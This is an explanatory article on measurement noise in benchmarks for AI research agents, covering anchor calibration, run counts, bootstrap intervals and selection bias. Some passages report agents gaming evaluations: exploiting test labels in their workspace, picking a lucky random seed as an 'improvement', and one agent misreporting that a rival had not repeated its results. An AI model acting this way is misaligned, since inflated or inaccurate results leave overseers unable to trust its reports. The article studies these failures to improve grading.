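Builders can measure both anchors with their own grader and machines, or quote someone else's scores, as DeltaML-Bench does for its baselines. Quoting saves compute, but the quoted score may come from different hardware, software or test data.

The NanoGPT speedrun shows how anchors measured under different conditions can reward slower code. The 21st record originally took 2.933 minutes, but 3.014 after the rules and software changed. The next record took 2.990 minutes under the new conditions. Suppose a task gives an agent the code of the 21st record and asks it to match the next one, and the builders use 2.933 and 2.990 as the anchors. An agent that changes nothing takes 3.014 minutes and gets (3.014 − 2.933) / (2.990 − 2.933), or 1.42. An agent that matches the new record gets only 1.00, and one that makes the code slower gets more than 1.42. If the builders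 measure both anchors under the new conditions, the agent that changes nothing gets 0 and the one that matches the new record gets 1, as they should.

In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) turned this contest into 19 tasks, in each of which an agent tries to get from one record to the next. Their score is the fraction of the human speed-up that the agent recovers, which is the same as the anchored score. They ran every human record three times on their own cluster and used those times as the anchors, so that agents and human records were timed on the same hardware. The new times followed the published ones closely.

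The exception was the seventh record, whose entire gain came from upgrading PyTorch. Zhao and colleagues didn't know which version the earlier records had used, so they ran them all with the newer one, and the gain disappeared. They left this record out of the benchmark. If they had used the published times as anchors, an agent on their cluster would have started with the upgrade already installed and received credit for a speed-up it hadn't produced.

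*NatureBench* takes its reference scores from the source papers and checked some of them by experiment. It gave two agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the papers and told them to reproduce the methods. It scored each attempt by the relative gap, which is the agent's result minus the published result, divided by the absolute value of the published result, with the sign set so that positive is better. A gap of −0.05 or better counted as a success. In the final set of 90 tasks, Opus succeeded on 30 and DeepSeek on 21. On the 16 tasks where both succeeded, the median gap was −0.0026, and 90% of the gaps were within 0.031 of zero.

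The builders conclude that the anchors are well calibrated, but the evidence covers only part of the benchmark. The 16 tasks are ones where both agents beat the published score or came within 0.05 of it, so large shortfalls couldn't appear among them. Large gains could have appeared but were rare, which suggests that few of these 16 anchors are too easy. Both agents failed on 55 other tasks. The builders attribute most of the failures to limited time and compute, and to agents simplifying the methods. This is plausible, since each attempt had only four hours, but those anchors remain unconfirmed.

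A small relative gap can also be a large error on the anchored scale. In the invented task, a relative gap of 0.031 would be a loss difference of 0.031 × 3.40 = 0.105, more than half the distance between the starting solution and the reference.

The 16 tasks also show the problem with setting the pass mark at the reference score. *NatureBench* counts an agent as matching a paper if the gap is zero or better. The median gap was slightly below zero, so at least half of these successful reproductions would not have counted as matches.

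### Noise in the anchored score

Re-measured anchors are averages of a few noisy runs, so they contain errors too. Let *x* be the submission's loss and *z* its anchored score. If the errors in *x*, the start and the reference are independent and small compared with the distance between the anchors, then

variance of *z* ≈ [σ*x*² + (1 − *z*)² σstart² + *z*² σref²] / (reference − start)²

Each σ is the standard deviation of the error in that number. An error in the starting score matters most for submissions that score near 0 and has no effect at 1. An error in the reference score has no effect at 0 and matters more as the score rises.

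With exact anchors, the anchored score of 0.75 for a loss of 3.45 has a standard deviation of 0.056. If the builders measure each anchor with one run, all three standard deviations are 0.0112, and the formula gives

√(0.0112² × (1 + 0.25² + 0.75²)) / 0.20 = 0.071

Averaging five runs on five machines for each anchor reduces the anchors' standard deviations to 0.0050 and gives a result of 0.059, so it removes most of the extra noise.

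An error in an anchor is the same for every agent on the task, unlike the noise in a submission. If the builders record the reference as 3.39 instead of 3.40, the distance between the anchors grows from 0.20 to 0.21, and every anchored score shrinks by about 5%. The agents' order doesn't change, but a claim that an agent matched the reference may become false, and the task contributes a different amount to an average over many tasks.

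The distance between the anchors matters much more than the number of runs. If the starting solution had a loss of 3.42, the distance would be 0.02 instead of 0.20, and the same noise in loss would be ten times as large on the anchored scale. Even with exact anchors, the score from a single run would have a standard deviation of 0.56, so retraining a submission could easily move it from 0.75 to 0.2 or 1.3. With one run per anchor, the reference would have a higher measured loss than the starting solution about one time in ten, which would reverse the scale. The formula no longer holds in such cases, because the errors aren't small compared with the distance.

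Under the new conditions, the 21st and 22nd speedrun records differ by only 1.4 seconds, or 0.8% of the running time. If a single timing had a standard deviation of 0.5%, or 0.9 seconds, the anchored score for a task between these two records would have a standard deviation of about 0.6, even if the anchors were measured perfectly.

Builders can widen the gap between the starting score and the reference score by giving the agent a worse starting solution. But if they deliberately slow down the starting script, for example, an agent can earn most of the score by undoing the slowdown, and the difference between a good and a very good submission is as hard to measure as before. A stronger reference solution also widens the gap, without adding easy points.

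## How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose two agents submit solutions to the invented task, and the solutions' losses would average 3.45 and 3.44 over many runs. The loss has a standard deviation of 0.0112 from run to run, so if the builders train each solution once, the worse solution will get the better score about 26% of the time. Averaging several runs makes this less likely. The number of runs needed depends on the noise, the size of the difference and how sure the builders want to be.

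### From the noise to a number of runs

The builders train each solution *n* times and compare the average scores. If a single run's score has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). By convention, the difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Two equally good solutions would differ by that much only 5% of the time, which is called the significance level.

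The builders also want a good chance of noticing a real difference, which statisticians call power. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured one would fall short half the time. For a power of 80%, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because a bell-shaped quantity falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean only 20% of the time. The true difference Δ therefore has to be (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/*n*), and solving for *n* gives

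*n* = 2 (*z*significance + *z*power)² σ² / Δ²

where the two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84. For the invented task, *n* = 2 × 2.80² × 0.0112² / 0.01² = 19.7, so the builders need about 20 runs of each solution, or 40 GPU-hours. Because Δ is squared, telling apart losses that differ by 0.005 would take about 79 runs of each.

Builders often know how many runs they can do. They can then rearrange the formula to find the smallest difference they have an 80% chance of detecting, which is 2.80 × σ√(2/*n*). The last column of the table is for builders who don't know σ and have to estimate it from the same runs, so it uses the larger multipliers of Student's t distribution.

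| Runs of each solution | Smallest detectable difference in loss | The same in anchored score | In loss, if σ is estimated from these runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.026 | 0.13 | 0.034 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.10 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.07 | 0.015 |
| 20 | 0.010 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

With five runs of each solution, the builders would notice the difference of 0.01 less than a third of the time.

Large differences need very few runs. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three students prepared a record for the NanoGPT speedrun, which has a target loss of 3.28. They ran each idea once and dropped about a third of them after that run. One change made training 15% faster but left the loss 0.04 above the target. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.0014, so a second run was unnecessary. Ideas that survived usually got eight runs. djdumpling considers effects smaller than about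 one standard deviation undetectable with eight runs. By the formula, an effect of one standard deviation would be detected about half the time, and an effect would have to be 1.4 standard deviations, or 0.002, to have an 80% chance of being detected.

### How well a few runs measure the noise

All this assumes that the builders know σ, but an estimate from a few runs can be far off. For normally distributed scores, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate with three runs, from 0.60 to 2.9 times with five, and from 0.69 to 1.8 times with ten. For example, three runs with losses of 3.39, 3.40 and 3.41 give an estimate of 0.01 and an interval from about 0.005 to 0.063.

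The error gets larger when builders use the estimate to plan a comparison, because the number of runs needed grows with σ². Suppose three trial runs of the reference solution gave the estimate of 0.0112. Detecting a difference of 0.01 might take as few as 6 runs of each solution or as many as 780. With ten trial runs, the range would be 10 to 66. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) suggests about ten trial runs.

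Builders can also estimate noise by pooling runs of different solutions. If they train five solutions three times each and average the five variances, the estimate is about as reliable as one from 11 runs of a single solution. This works only if the solutions are about equally noisy, so a solution that sometimes fails to train should have its own estimate.

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how much extra runs narrow the 95% interval around a mean score. CRAX is a benchmark for reinforcement learning with safety limits, in which simulated robots have to move or reach for things without, for example, entering hazard zones. They trained eight methods with 20 seeds in each of eight environments, then calculated how wide the interval would have been with fewer seeds. On average, it extended about 90% of the mean score to each side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22%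 with five.

Most of this early gain comes from Student's t, whose multiplier falls from 4.30 with three runs to 2.78 with five. Going from three runs to five therefore halves the interval even if the spread between runs stays the same. Tomilin and colleagues described the gains after five seeds as small, and used ten for their main results. At ten seeds the interval was about 5% of the mean in the two easiest environments, but still around 30% in three others, partly because training occasionally failed there. Using the same number of seeds for a whole benchmark will therefore waste runs on some tasks and leave others with too few.

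In two of the environments, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree and the later ones did not. Builders who had stopped at three would have seen only that agreement, so they would have had no warning that the scores were noisy.

More seeds also don't fix an unfair comparison. In one environment, changing one training setting raised three methods' rewards from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of a method that had been beating them. More runs with the original setting would only have measured more precisely a difference caused by poor tuning.

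### Scores that are not bell-shaped

Some training methods either work or fail, with few scores in between. Sahu and Pandey (2026) found this in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, when they fine-tuned a model that operates websites from screenshots. On a copy of the job site Indeed, the model never switched on the filter for remote jobs because it treated the filter as already on. They trained it to click the filter five times, each with a different seed, and tested each version on 21 screens. The shares of correct clicks were 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76.

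An earlier draft of their paper reported a score of 0 out of 14 and concluded that training could not correct this mistake. They withdrew the claim after the repeated runs. With ten runs, the scores seemed to form two groups, near 0.09 and 0.80, although a statistical test for two groups gave only *p* = 0.07. The same test had given *p* = 0.38 with five runs.

Sahu and Pandey then estimated how such noise would affect improvements published by other researchers. They took a gain of 7.7 percentage points, reported for a different system on phone tasks, and combined it with their own standard deviation of about 0.3. Comparing one run of each method would then show a loss instead of a gain 33% to 44% of the time. Even a gain of 20 points would appear as a loss 25% to 34% of the time. Nobody has shown that the phone system is as noisy as theirs, so this is not evidence that the published gain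 was false, but it does show that single runs are unreliable on a task with this much noise. They calculate that telling apart two methods whose success rates differ by 0.18 would take about 46 runs of each, close to the 44 from the formula above.

For scores like these, the usual interval based on Student's t can give impossible values. The five Indeed runs average 0.53, and the 95% interval is 0.05 to 1.02, although no success rate can exceed 1. The bootstrap avoids this by using the measured scores themselves instead of a bell curve. It works as follows:

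1. Draw five scores at random from the five measured ones, putting each back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Average the five.
3. Repeat this about 10,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

For the Indeed runs, this gives 0.21 to 0.82. The interval is probably too narrow, because five runs can't show all the scores that training might produce. Krishnamachari warns that bootstrap intervals become too optimistic with fewer than about eight runs.

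The bootstrap also has to draw whole runs. Sahu and Pandey report an interval of 0.44 to 0.63 for the same five runs, less than a third as wide, because they drew from the 105 individual results (21 screens for each of five models) as though these were independent. But the results of one model tend to succeed or fail together, so the experiment has only five independent observations. Krishnamachari calls this mistake pseudoreplication. In the invented task, treating every token in the test text as a separate run would be the same mistake and would make the standard error far too small.

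### Pairing runs

Instead of averaging noise away, builders can sometimes cancel it, as they do with the machine effect when they run both solutions on the same machine. They repeat this on several machines and analyse the differences within the pairs. Let *s* be the standard deviation of these differences. The number of pairs is then

*n* = (*z*significance + *z*power)² *s*² / Δ²

In the invented task, sharing machines leaves only the seed noise, so *s* = √2 × 0.010 = 0.0141, and the builders need 16 pairs instead of 20 separate runs of each solution. The saving is small because the machines differ little. If the standard deviation between machines were 0.020 instead of 0.005, the builders would need 79 separate runs of each solution, but still only 16 pairs.

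Pairing can slightly widen the interval when there are few runs. Five pairs give only five differences for estimating the noise, so the *t* multiplier is 2.78, compared with 2.31 for ten separate runs. In the invented task, the interval for the difference in loss would typically be ±0.018 with five pairs and ±0.016 without pairing. Pairing reduces the noise, but the builders need more pairs before that makes up for the larger multiplier.

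Running two scripts with the same seeds is less useful than running them on the same machines, because even small differences between the scripts soon make their training runs diverge. Krishnamachari advises generating the random inputs once and giving them to both programs. For a training task, that could mean saving the order of the training data in a file, but the runs would still diverge.

Pairing works better with a factor that shifts both solutions' scores in the same direction, such as the test questions or the choice of training examples. In the Indeed experiment, the batch of training examples accounted for 48% of the variance and the seed for no more than 10%. Training two methods on the same batches might therefore make their comparison much less noisy, whereas sharing only the seeds would leave most of the noise.

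Even without pairing, the builders should mix up the order of the runs. If they train one solution in the morning and the other in the afternoon, when the cluster is busier, they can't separate the effect of the solution from the effect of the time of day.

### Four rules in force

The NanoGPT speedrun requires entrants to submit enough training logs to show, at *p* < 0.01, that their average loss is no higher than 3.28, according to *Modded-NanoGPT*. This keeps out a program that is fast but reaches the target only on lucky runs. Since the target is a fixed number, entrants have to repeat only their own program, not the previous record. If the standard deviation is 0.0014 and the program's true average is 0.001 below the target, they need about 20 runs for an 80% chance of passing. If the average is 0.002 below, they need about five, or a few more because they also have to estimate the standard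 deviation. An entrant can therefore reduce the number of runs needed by training slightly longer, but this makes the record slower.

The ten runs in the entry that djdumpling describes had an average loss of 3.27865 and a standard deviation of 0.00105, which gives *p* = 0.0014 for the test against 3.28. djdumpling presents this value as a comparison with the previous record, whose loss averaged 3.27941, but that comparison gives a *p* of about 0.2, so the data don't show that the new program reaches a lower loss. The rule doesn't require a lower loss than the previous record, and the new program saved 0.55 seconds, several times the standard error of that difference.

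Ten runs of about 80 seconds on eight GPUs take 1.8 GPU-hours, and few tasks for agents take so little compute to repeat. When the contest began in 2024, a run took 45 minutes, so ten would have taken 60 GPU-hours. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that the record had fallen to 1.43 minutes by March 2026.

Prime Intellect reports that the speedrun's optimizer track has a similar requirement. Results must exceed a statistical noise floor, to stop entrants from trying seeds until they get a lucky result.

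OpenAI's Parameter Golf is a contest to train the best language model in under ten minutes on eight H100 GPUs. Its rules require *record submissions* to include enough logs to show, at *p* < 0.01, an improvement of at least 0.005 nats (the unit of loss in the invented task). An ordinary significance test would accept any real improvement, however small, given enough runs. This rule excludes trivial improvements, but it also rejects small useful ones unless an entrant combines several of them.

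If the noise is the same as in the speedrun, detecting a true improvement of 0.006 takes about 20 runs, which use 27 GPU-hours for training and up to 27 more for evaluation. OpenAI waives the statistical test for entries that only make the same training faster, and may disqualify entrants who search for lucky seeds.

MLPerf Training, the industry benchmark of training speed, requires between 3 and 40 runs depending on the benchmark. Its organisers drop the extreme times before averaging, so a run that stalls because of a network fault or finishes early because of a lucky seed has little effect on the result. With three runs, dropping the fastest and slowest leaves only the middle one. On the Llama 3.1 8B benchmark, the amount of training needed has a standard deviation of about 3%, so the average of ten runs has a standard error of about 1%. Because MLPerf has no significance test, readers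 have to judge whether a 2% gap between two systems is real or just noise.

MLS-Bench asks for several seeds only on tasks with noisy scores. Suppose 40 of its 140 tasks were noisy and got three seeds each. Testing one method would then take 220 runs, instead of the 420 needed if every task got three seeds. But a few runs of a noisy task can agree by chance, as they did in two of the CRAX environments. A builder who applies such a rule should therefore run the reference solution about ten times to decide whether a task is noisy, which takes less compute than running every later submission several times.

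### When the agents are being compared

So far the solutions have been fixed. To compare two agents, each agent has to attempt the task several times, and the spread among its scores includes variation between its attempts as well as scoring noise. Suppose that in the invented task, the true quality of an agent's solutions has a standard deviation of 0.20 on the anchored scale, and scoring noise has one of 0.056. The total standard deviation is then √(0.20² + 0.056²), or 0.21. Training every submission four times would reduce the total only to 0.20, so the compute is better used for new attempts. To detect a difference of 0.10 between two agents on this one task, the builders would need about 70 attempts by each.

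Benchmarks use far fewer runs. *MLE-Bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turns 75 past competitions from the data science site Kaggle into tasks for agents. It recommends repeating the whole benchmark with at least three seeds and reporting the average share of tasks on which the agent earns a medal, plus or minus one standard error. Grading is deterministic, so the spread in scores comes from the agents. At the recommended 24 hours per attempt, three repeats take 5,400 hours on a machine with one GPU.

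With three repeats of a bell-shaped score, a range of one standard error either side of the mean contains the agent's long-run average only 58% of the time. A 95% interval has to be 4.3 times as wide. On the public leaderboard, an agent called Thesis has 48.4 ± 3.6, so its 95% interval is 48.4 ± 15.7. Some entries have a standard error of zero on part of the benchmark. Disarray, the leading agent, has 90.91 ± 0.00 on the 22 easiest competitions because it won 20 medals in each repeat. As with the identical runs in CORE-Bench, this doesn't prove that there is no noise.

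*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated agent variation from scoring noise. Its 32 tasks ask agents to speed up scientific programs, so no model is trained, but the same statistics apply. An agent's score is the average share of running time it saves. Across three independent rounds, the standard deviation was 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 points for Hy4-Preview. When Liu and colleagues rescored the same submitted programs, the standard deviation was about 1.5 points for both agents.

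For GPT-6 Astra, scoring noise made up about a third of the variance, and the agent's choices made up the rest. Three rounds are too few to estimate this share precisely, and the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.07 to 3.30. Part of the scoring noise came from ten programs that passed the correctness checks in one scoring and failed them in the other.

On an earlier version of the benchmark, eight agents completed three rounds each. Hy4-Preview came first and Hy3 last in every round, so three rounds were enough to establish large differences. Grok 4.6 scored 27.5, 26.0 and 24.9, and GLM-5.3-Flash scored 25.4, 22.2 and 29.1. The third round alone would have put GLM-5.3-Flash ahead by four points, although its three-round average was slightly lower.

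Zhong and colleagues decline to rank agents on Agent4Sci, their collection of scientific benchmarks, because long attempts vary too much from one to the next. Claude Opus 4.6 improved on the published methods by 10.4% on average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 9.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 6.8% and Codex by 4.4%. One benchmark, on electricity grids, contributed 3.2 of Opus's 10.4 points, and without that success Opus would have been close to Gemini.

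Many of the Agent4Sci scores are averages over two to seven seeds or splits of the data. Averaging reduces the scoring noise of each solution but not the agent variation, because each solution comes from one long attempt. An attempt takes 12 hours on eight GPUs, so repeating it once for each of the 20 benchmarks would use at least 1,920 GPU-hours per agent.

How failed attempts are counted can matter more than the noise. In the latest Accelerate Bench results, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.4 when three attempts stopped by the provider's safety filter were counted as zeros. It averaged 65.6 on the other 29 tasks. Liu and colleagues repeat attempts interrupted by an infrastructure fault and keep the new result whatever it is, but they count failures caused by the agent. The MLE-bench maintainers counted missing attempts as failures for several leaderboard entries. Krishnamachari advises writing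 these rules down before the first run, because anyone who decides afterwards will know which choice favours which agent.

### More tasks or more attempts

With a fixed budget, builders can give each agent many attempts at a few tasks or a few attempts at many tasks. Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, worked out this trade-off for robots that open doors and drawers in randomly arranged IKEA shelves. Applied to agents and tasks, their formula is

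variance of average score = (variance between tasks + variance between attempts / attempts per task) / number of tasks

More attempts per task reduce only the error that comes from variance between attempts, while more tasks also reduce the error that comes from variance between tasks. Suppose an agent's expected anchored score varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.30, and its attempts at one task vary with a standard deviation of 0.21. Three attempts at each of 20 tasks give the average a standard error of 0.072. One attempt at each of 60 tasks uses the same number of attempts and gives a standard error of 0.047. Unlimited attempts at the 20 tasks would reduce it only to 0.067.

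These standard errors measure how well the average predicts the agent's score on other tasks of the same kind. A reader who cares only about the 20 tasks in the benchmark can leave out the variance between tasks, and three attempts at each task then give a standard error of 0.027. The standard errors on the MLE-bench leaderboard also leave out the variance between tasks, because every repeat uses the same 75 competitions.

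When two agents attempt the same tasks, hard tasks lower both scores, so comparing the scores task by task removes much of the variance. Agents also have different strengths, so the gap between them varies across tasks, and 60 tasks with one attempt each give a more precise comparison than 20 tasks with three. If the true gap has a standard deviation of 0.20 across tasks, the standard error of the average difference is 0.046 with 60 tasks and 0.059 with 20. If the gap were the same on every task, only the total number of attempts would matter, and the two designs would be equally precise.

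The Accelerate Bench results suggest that such differences in strengths are large. Liu and colleagues bootstrapped over tasks instead of runs and found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 led Claude Opus 5.5 by 8.0 points, with a 95% interval from 0.0 to 17.3. With 32 tasks, that interval implies that the gap had a standard deviation of about 25 points across tasks. On the earlier version of the benchmark, an agent's score on a task typically varied by 7 to 13 points between rounds. Noise of that size would explain 15% to 55% of the variance in the gap. The rest would come from differences between the tasks, including the three where Opus got zero because of the safety filter.

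Of the 120 possible pairs among the 16 agents, 64 had an interval that excluded zero. Below the top two agents, no agent could be told apart from the one ranked next to it. These intervals come from a single round. The run-to-run variation that Liu and colleagues measured separately is another reason not to rank agents that are a few points apart.

Running more attempts on existing tasks is sometimes better than adding new ones. Another attempt takes only compute, whereas a new task may take days or weeks to write, and its builders have to write a reference solution, measure its noise and check its grader. A hastily made task can also add an error that averaging can't remove. Builders with 20 sound tasks and a month before release may do better to run three attempts on each than to add 40 tasks they haven't checked.

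## Why the best of many noisy scores is too good

Calculating how many runs a comparison needs is simple when the builders choose the solutions before measuring them. But an agent working on a task trains one version after another and submits the one with the best score. That version is probably better than the others, but it has probably also been luckier, so its score overstates its quality.

### How luck accumulates

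Suppose the invented task allows 20 training runs of an hour each. The agent changes something before every run, but every version would still average a loss of 3.40 over many runs. A single run beats that average by more than 1.82 standard deviations only 3.4% of the time. The chance that none of the 20 runs does so is 0.966^20, or about one half, so the agent is as likely as not to see at least one run that lucky.

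The table shows how far the best of several equally good runs lies from their true average. The second column holds for any scores that follow a bell curve, and the others apply it to the invented task, where the scores of single runs have a standard deviation of 0.0112.

| Runs | Expected lead of the best run, in standard deviations | In loss | In anchored score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.009 | 0.05 |
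| 5 | 1.16 | 0.013 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.017 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.021 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.028 | 0.14 |

If an agent makes twenty runs without any real progress, its best score will still suggest a gain of 0.021 in loss, a tenth of the distance between the starting solution and the reference. The best score so far will fall two or three times on average after the first run, so the agent's log would seem to show steady improvement.

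In a real search some changes do help, and luck then matters less. Let σ be the scoring noise, τ the standard deviation of the versions' true quality, and *c* the number from the table's second column. If both follow a bell curve, the best version's measured lead averages *c* × √(τ² + σ²), and the part of it that is luck is

luck = *c* × σ² / √(τ² + σ²)

On the anchored scale, the noise σ is 0.056. If the agent tries 20 very different ideas, whose true scores have a spread τ of 0.20, the best measured score will on average be 0.39 above the average of the 20, and only 0.03 of that is luck. If it tries 20 small adjustments, with τ at 0.02, the best will be 0.11 above the average, and 0.10 of that is luck. Agents often begin with big changes and end with fine-tuning, so the gains late in a long search tend to owe the most to luck.

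A lucky score can also slow the search. Once the agent has recorded 3.379 for a solution that really averages 3.40, a new version that averages 3.39 will beat the record only about one time in six, so the agent will usually discard a real improvement.

### Three ways to get a false gain

An agent that keeps the best of many runs may believe that its last change helped when the score was only lucky. It could also change only the seed and submit the best result. This happened in autoresearch, a project in which an agent repeatedly edits a language model's training script and keeps whatever lowers the validation loss. A commenter in a Hacker News thread started by simonpure noticed that the last improvement in the project's progress plot was labeled "random seed 42 -> 137". In another session, seed 137 gave no improvement.

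Overfitting to a validation set is different because the fault is in the solution itself and recurs each time someone trains that solution. The agent repeatedly sees scores on the same data and keeps the changes that suit those particular examples. In the extreme case, it trains on them.

| Source of the gain | After retraining with new seeds | On new test data |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the best of many runs | Disappears | Remains if the chosen model really is better |
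| Picking a lucky seed | Disappears | Remains if the chosen model really is better |
| Overfitting to the validation set | Mostly remains | Disappears |

Whether a lucky model is really better depends on the task. Jordan's results suggest that a task with a tight time limit may produce lucky models that also do well on hidden data, although the same script would not produce them reliably.

### How much of the gap is overfitting

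In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (2025), Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues measured the gap between validation and test scores on 22 of the Kaggle competitions in MLE-bench. Their agents split the training data into five parts, tested each solution on each part in turn after training it on the other four, and submitted the solution with the best average. One agent's validation results kept improving over 24 hours, while its test results levelled off and fell slightly. Choosing the final solution by test score would have raised the share of attempts that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points.

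Toledo and colleagues call this systematic overfitting. But part of their estimate is luck, because they pick the solution with the best test score and then report that same score. Even if all of an agent's solutions were equally good, the one with the best test score would win more medals than one picked at random.

A team with some of the same members later gave a different explanation in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026). They first let agents choose their own validation data and report their own scores, and test results stalled again. They then used the same validation data for every solution, hid the answers, and had a separate program compute the scores. They also held back a second set, used only to choose the final submission.

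With self-reported scores, the agent's percentile rank among the human competitors was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. With the fixed evaluation, it rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same period. Choosing the final solution with the second set, which was unseen during the search, was hardly better than choosing it with the search set. If the agents had overfitted to the search set, choosing with the unseen set should have given noticeably better solutions.

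Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noise caused the earlier decline. When each solution has its own validation split, those with easier splits score higher, which increases σ and the amount by which luck inflates the best score. Bugs do even more damage, and in one case a solution's faulty evaluation gave it a perfect score on any data, so no correctly evaluated solution could displace it. The experiment can't separate the effect of lucky splits from that of faulty self-reported scores, since the fixed evaluation removed both.

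Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, also found little overfitting in ordinary search. Their agents trained models on eight datasets, some for several hundred rounds, and saw only a validation score after each round. Results on separate hidden data closely tracked the validation scores. When the researchers instead gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the hidden one at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

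In MLS-Bench, Lyu and colleagues tried two intensive search methods on tasks with three settings each, such as different datasets or model sizes, and hid one setting from the search. The first method, OpenEvolve, keeps a population of programs and repeatedly modifies the better ones. The second, test-time training, uses the scores to update the weights of the model that writes the programs. Scores on the two visible settings held steady or rose, but scores on the hidden setting fell.

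The two findings are compatible because Bertran and colleagues drew their hidden data from the same source as the validation data, whereas a new setting can require a different solution. The amount of search may also matter. In the main MLS-Bench experiments, where agents could run at most three tests, most models narrowed the gap between the familiar settings and an unusual one by their final submission. The evidence for test-time training comes from only two tasks, so it shows that this kind of overfitting happens but not how often.

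### What the grader can do about it

The grader can retrain the model by running the agent's script with new seeds. It has to override any seed in the script and delete saved weights and stored data orders, since any of these can preserve a lucky run.

The builders shouldn't leave this check to the agents. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how Claude reported that Codex, a rival agent, had repeated none of its results with other seeds. Codex had run such repeats, but Claude missed them because their file names followed a different pattern.

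**Grading on data the agent has not seen** removes gains from overfitting, including those from exploiting test labels directly. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) found that agents with test labels in their workspace exploited them in 403 of 1,326 runs. The protection lasts only while the score on the unseen data stays hidden, because an agent that receives it after every submission can use those data as another validation set. Testing whether a method works more widely requires hidden settings as well as hidden examples.

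Cutting the scoring calls from 20 to 3 lowers the expected luck in the invented task from 0.021 to 0.009, provided the agent can't run equally good tests on its own data. MLS-Bench lets an agent submit any of its three test results, so some of this luck can remain there, although averaging over seeds on the noisy tasks reduces it.

Another option is to tell the agent only whether a submission is the best so far. Bertran and colleagues tried this on eight datasets, and on all of them the agents did as well as or slightly better than agents that saw full scores. The restriction also limits how much the agent can learn about the validation data, because with at most 50 submissions, the first seven improvements can occur in only about 14 million ways. This bounds the gap between measured and true accuracy. With 5,000 validation examples and 95% confidence, the gap is at most 2.4 percentage points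 for the first best-so-far model and 4.7 points for the seventh.

The guarantee applies to the trained model, so a model whose accuracy comes from a lucky seed can pass. The grader still has to retrain the model to find out how good the script is.

Suppose the builders credit any run that beats the known average by two standard deviations. One run with no real improvement passes 2.3% of the time, but at least one of 20 such runs passes 37% of the time, and at least one of 100 passes 90% of the time. Raising the threshold to 2.8 standard deviations would lower the chance for 20 runs to 5%. A simpler approach is to let the agent search freely and apply the threshold only to new runs of the version it picks.

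### Two searches with a noise threshold

*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a research agent with such a check built in. The agent adjusts the settings of a script that trains a small network to steer a simulated spacecraft. Before crediting any gain, Jain and Linares train the baseline with ten seeds to measure the noise. When the search ends, they retrain its best few versions with ten new seeds each. They credit a version only if its average beats the baseline's by at least two of the baseline's standard deviations and every run meets the safety rules.

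The retraining changed the winner on both of their problems. In one, the spacecraft has to dock without entering a forbidden zone, and lower scores are better. The best single run scored 0.33, but its settings averaged 0.61 over ten new seeds (standard deviation 0.24). A wider network averaged 0.38 (standard deviation 0.07) and replaced it. In the other problem, the spacecraft flies to a target point. The best single run missed by 0.094 metres, while the version that Jain and Linares finally selected missed by 0.101 metres on average.

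The selected versions beat the baselines by 5.2 and 15 standard deviations, so these results hardly tested the threshold. The rule would be strict for smaller gains, because a real gain of one standard deviation would fail it about 99 times in 100. For the invented task, it would require an improvement of 0.022 in loss.

The flight to a target point also shows why noise measured on the baseline may not suit a much better solution. The baseline missed by 4.04 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.26, while the selected version's standard deviation was 0.007. Once a version misses by less than 0.26 metres, even a perfect one can't beat it by one baseline standard deviation. Builders who want to compare good solutions need to measure the noise again on solutions with similar scores.

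Prime Intellect's agents searched on a much larger scale. The best of 10,000 equally good runs would beat the average by about 3.85 standard deviations, or 0.005 in loss if the standard deviation is 0.0014, as in djdumpling's speedrun entry. In its log, Claude called retraining one candidate with new seeds a lottery, and later wrote that the contest's noise floor had blocked it. According to a progress table, one of Claude's accepted results was based on 31 runs and a similar one by Codex on eight.

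A search that keeps every apparent gain also keeps changes that do nothing or cause harm. Prime Intellect had the agents remove components one at a time and retest. These removals and some retuning cut about 20 training steps from Claude's record, because some of the components had been making the result worse.

In a later speedrun benchmark, Prime Intellect found that models could detect smaller differences between two versions by training both with the same seed. Sharing a seed gave almost no benefit with Reveron-Fonseca's networks, so builders would have to test whether it helps on their own task. Even where it does, a version that scores better on one seed still has to score better on others.

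### What retraining costs

One fresh run removes the selection bias, because nobody chose it for its score. In the 20-run example, the agent's best score is typically off by about 0.022 in loss, and the score from a single fresh run by 0.011. Five fresh runs on five machines reduce the error to 0.005. One run adds 5% to the compute the agent has already used, and five add 25%.

The share of compute spent on checking results varies widely. Prime Intellect's agents used about 14,000 GPU-hours, or 1.4 per run, so 31 confirming runs took roughly 43 GPU-hours, or 0.3% of the total. In the docking problem, the agent's search took 23 runs, while measuring the noise and retraining two candidates took 30. An agent with time for only one full training run doesn't choose between full runs, so there is no such selection to correct for, and retraining would double the compute for little benefit.

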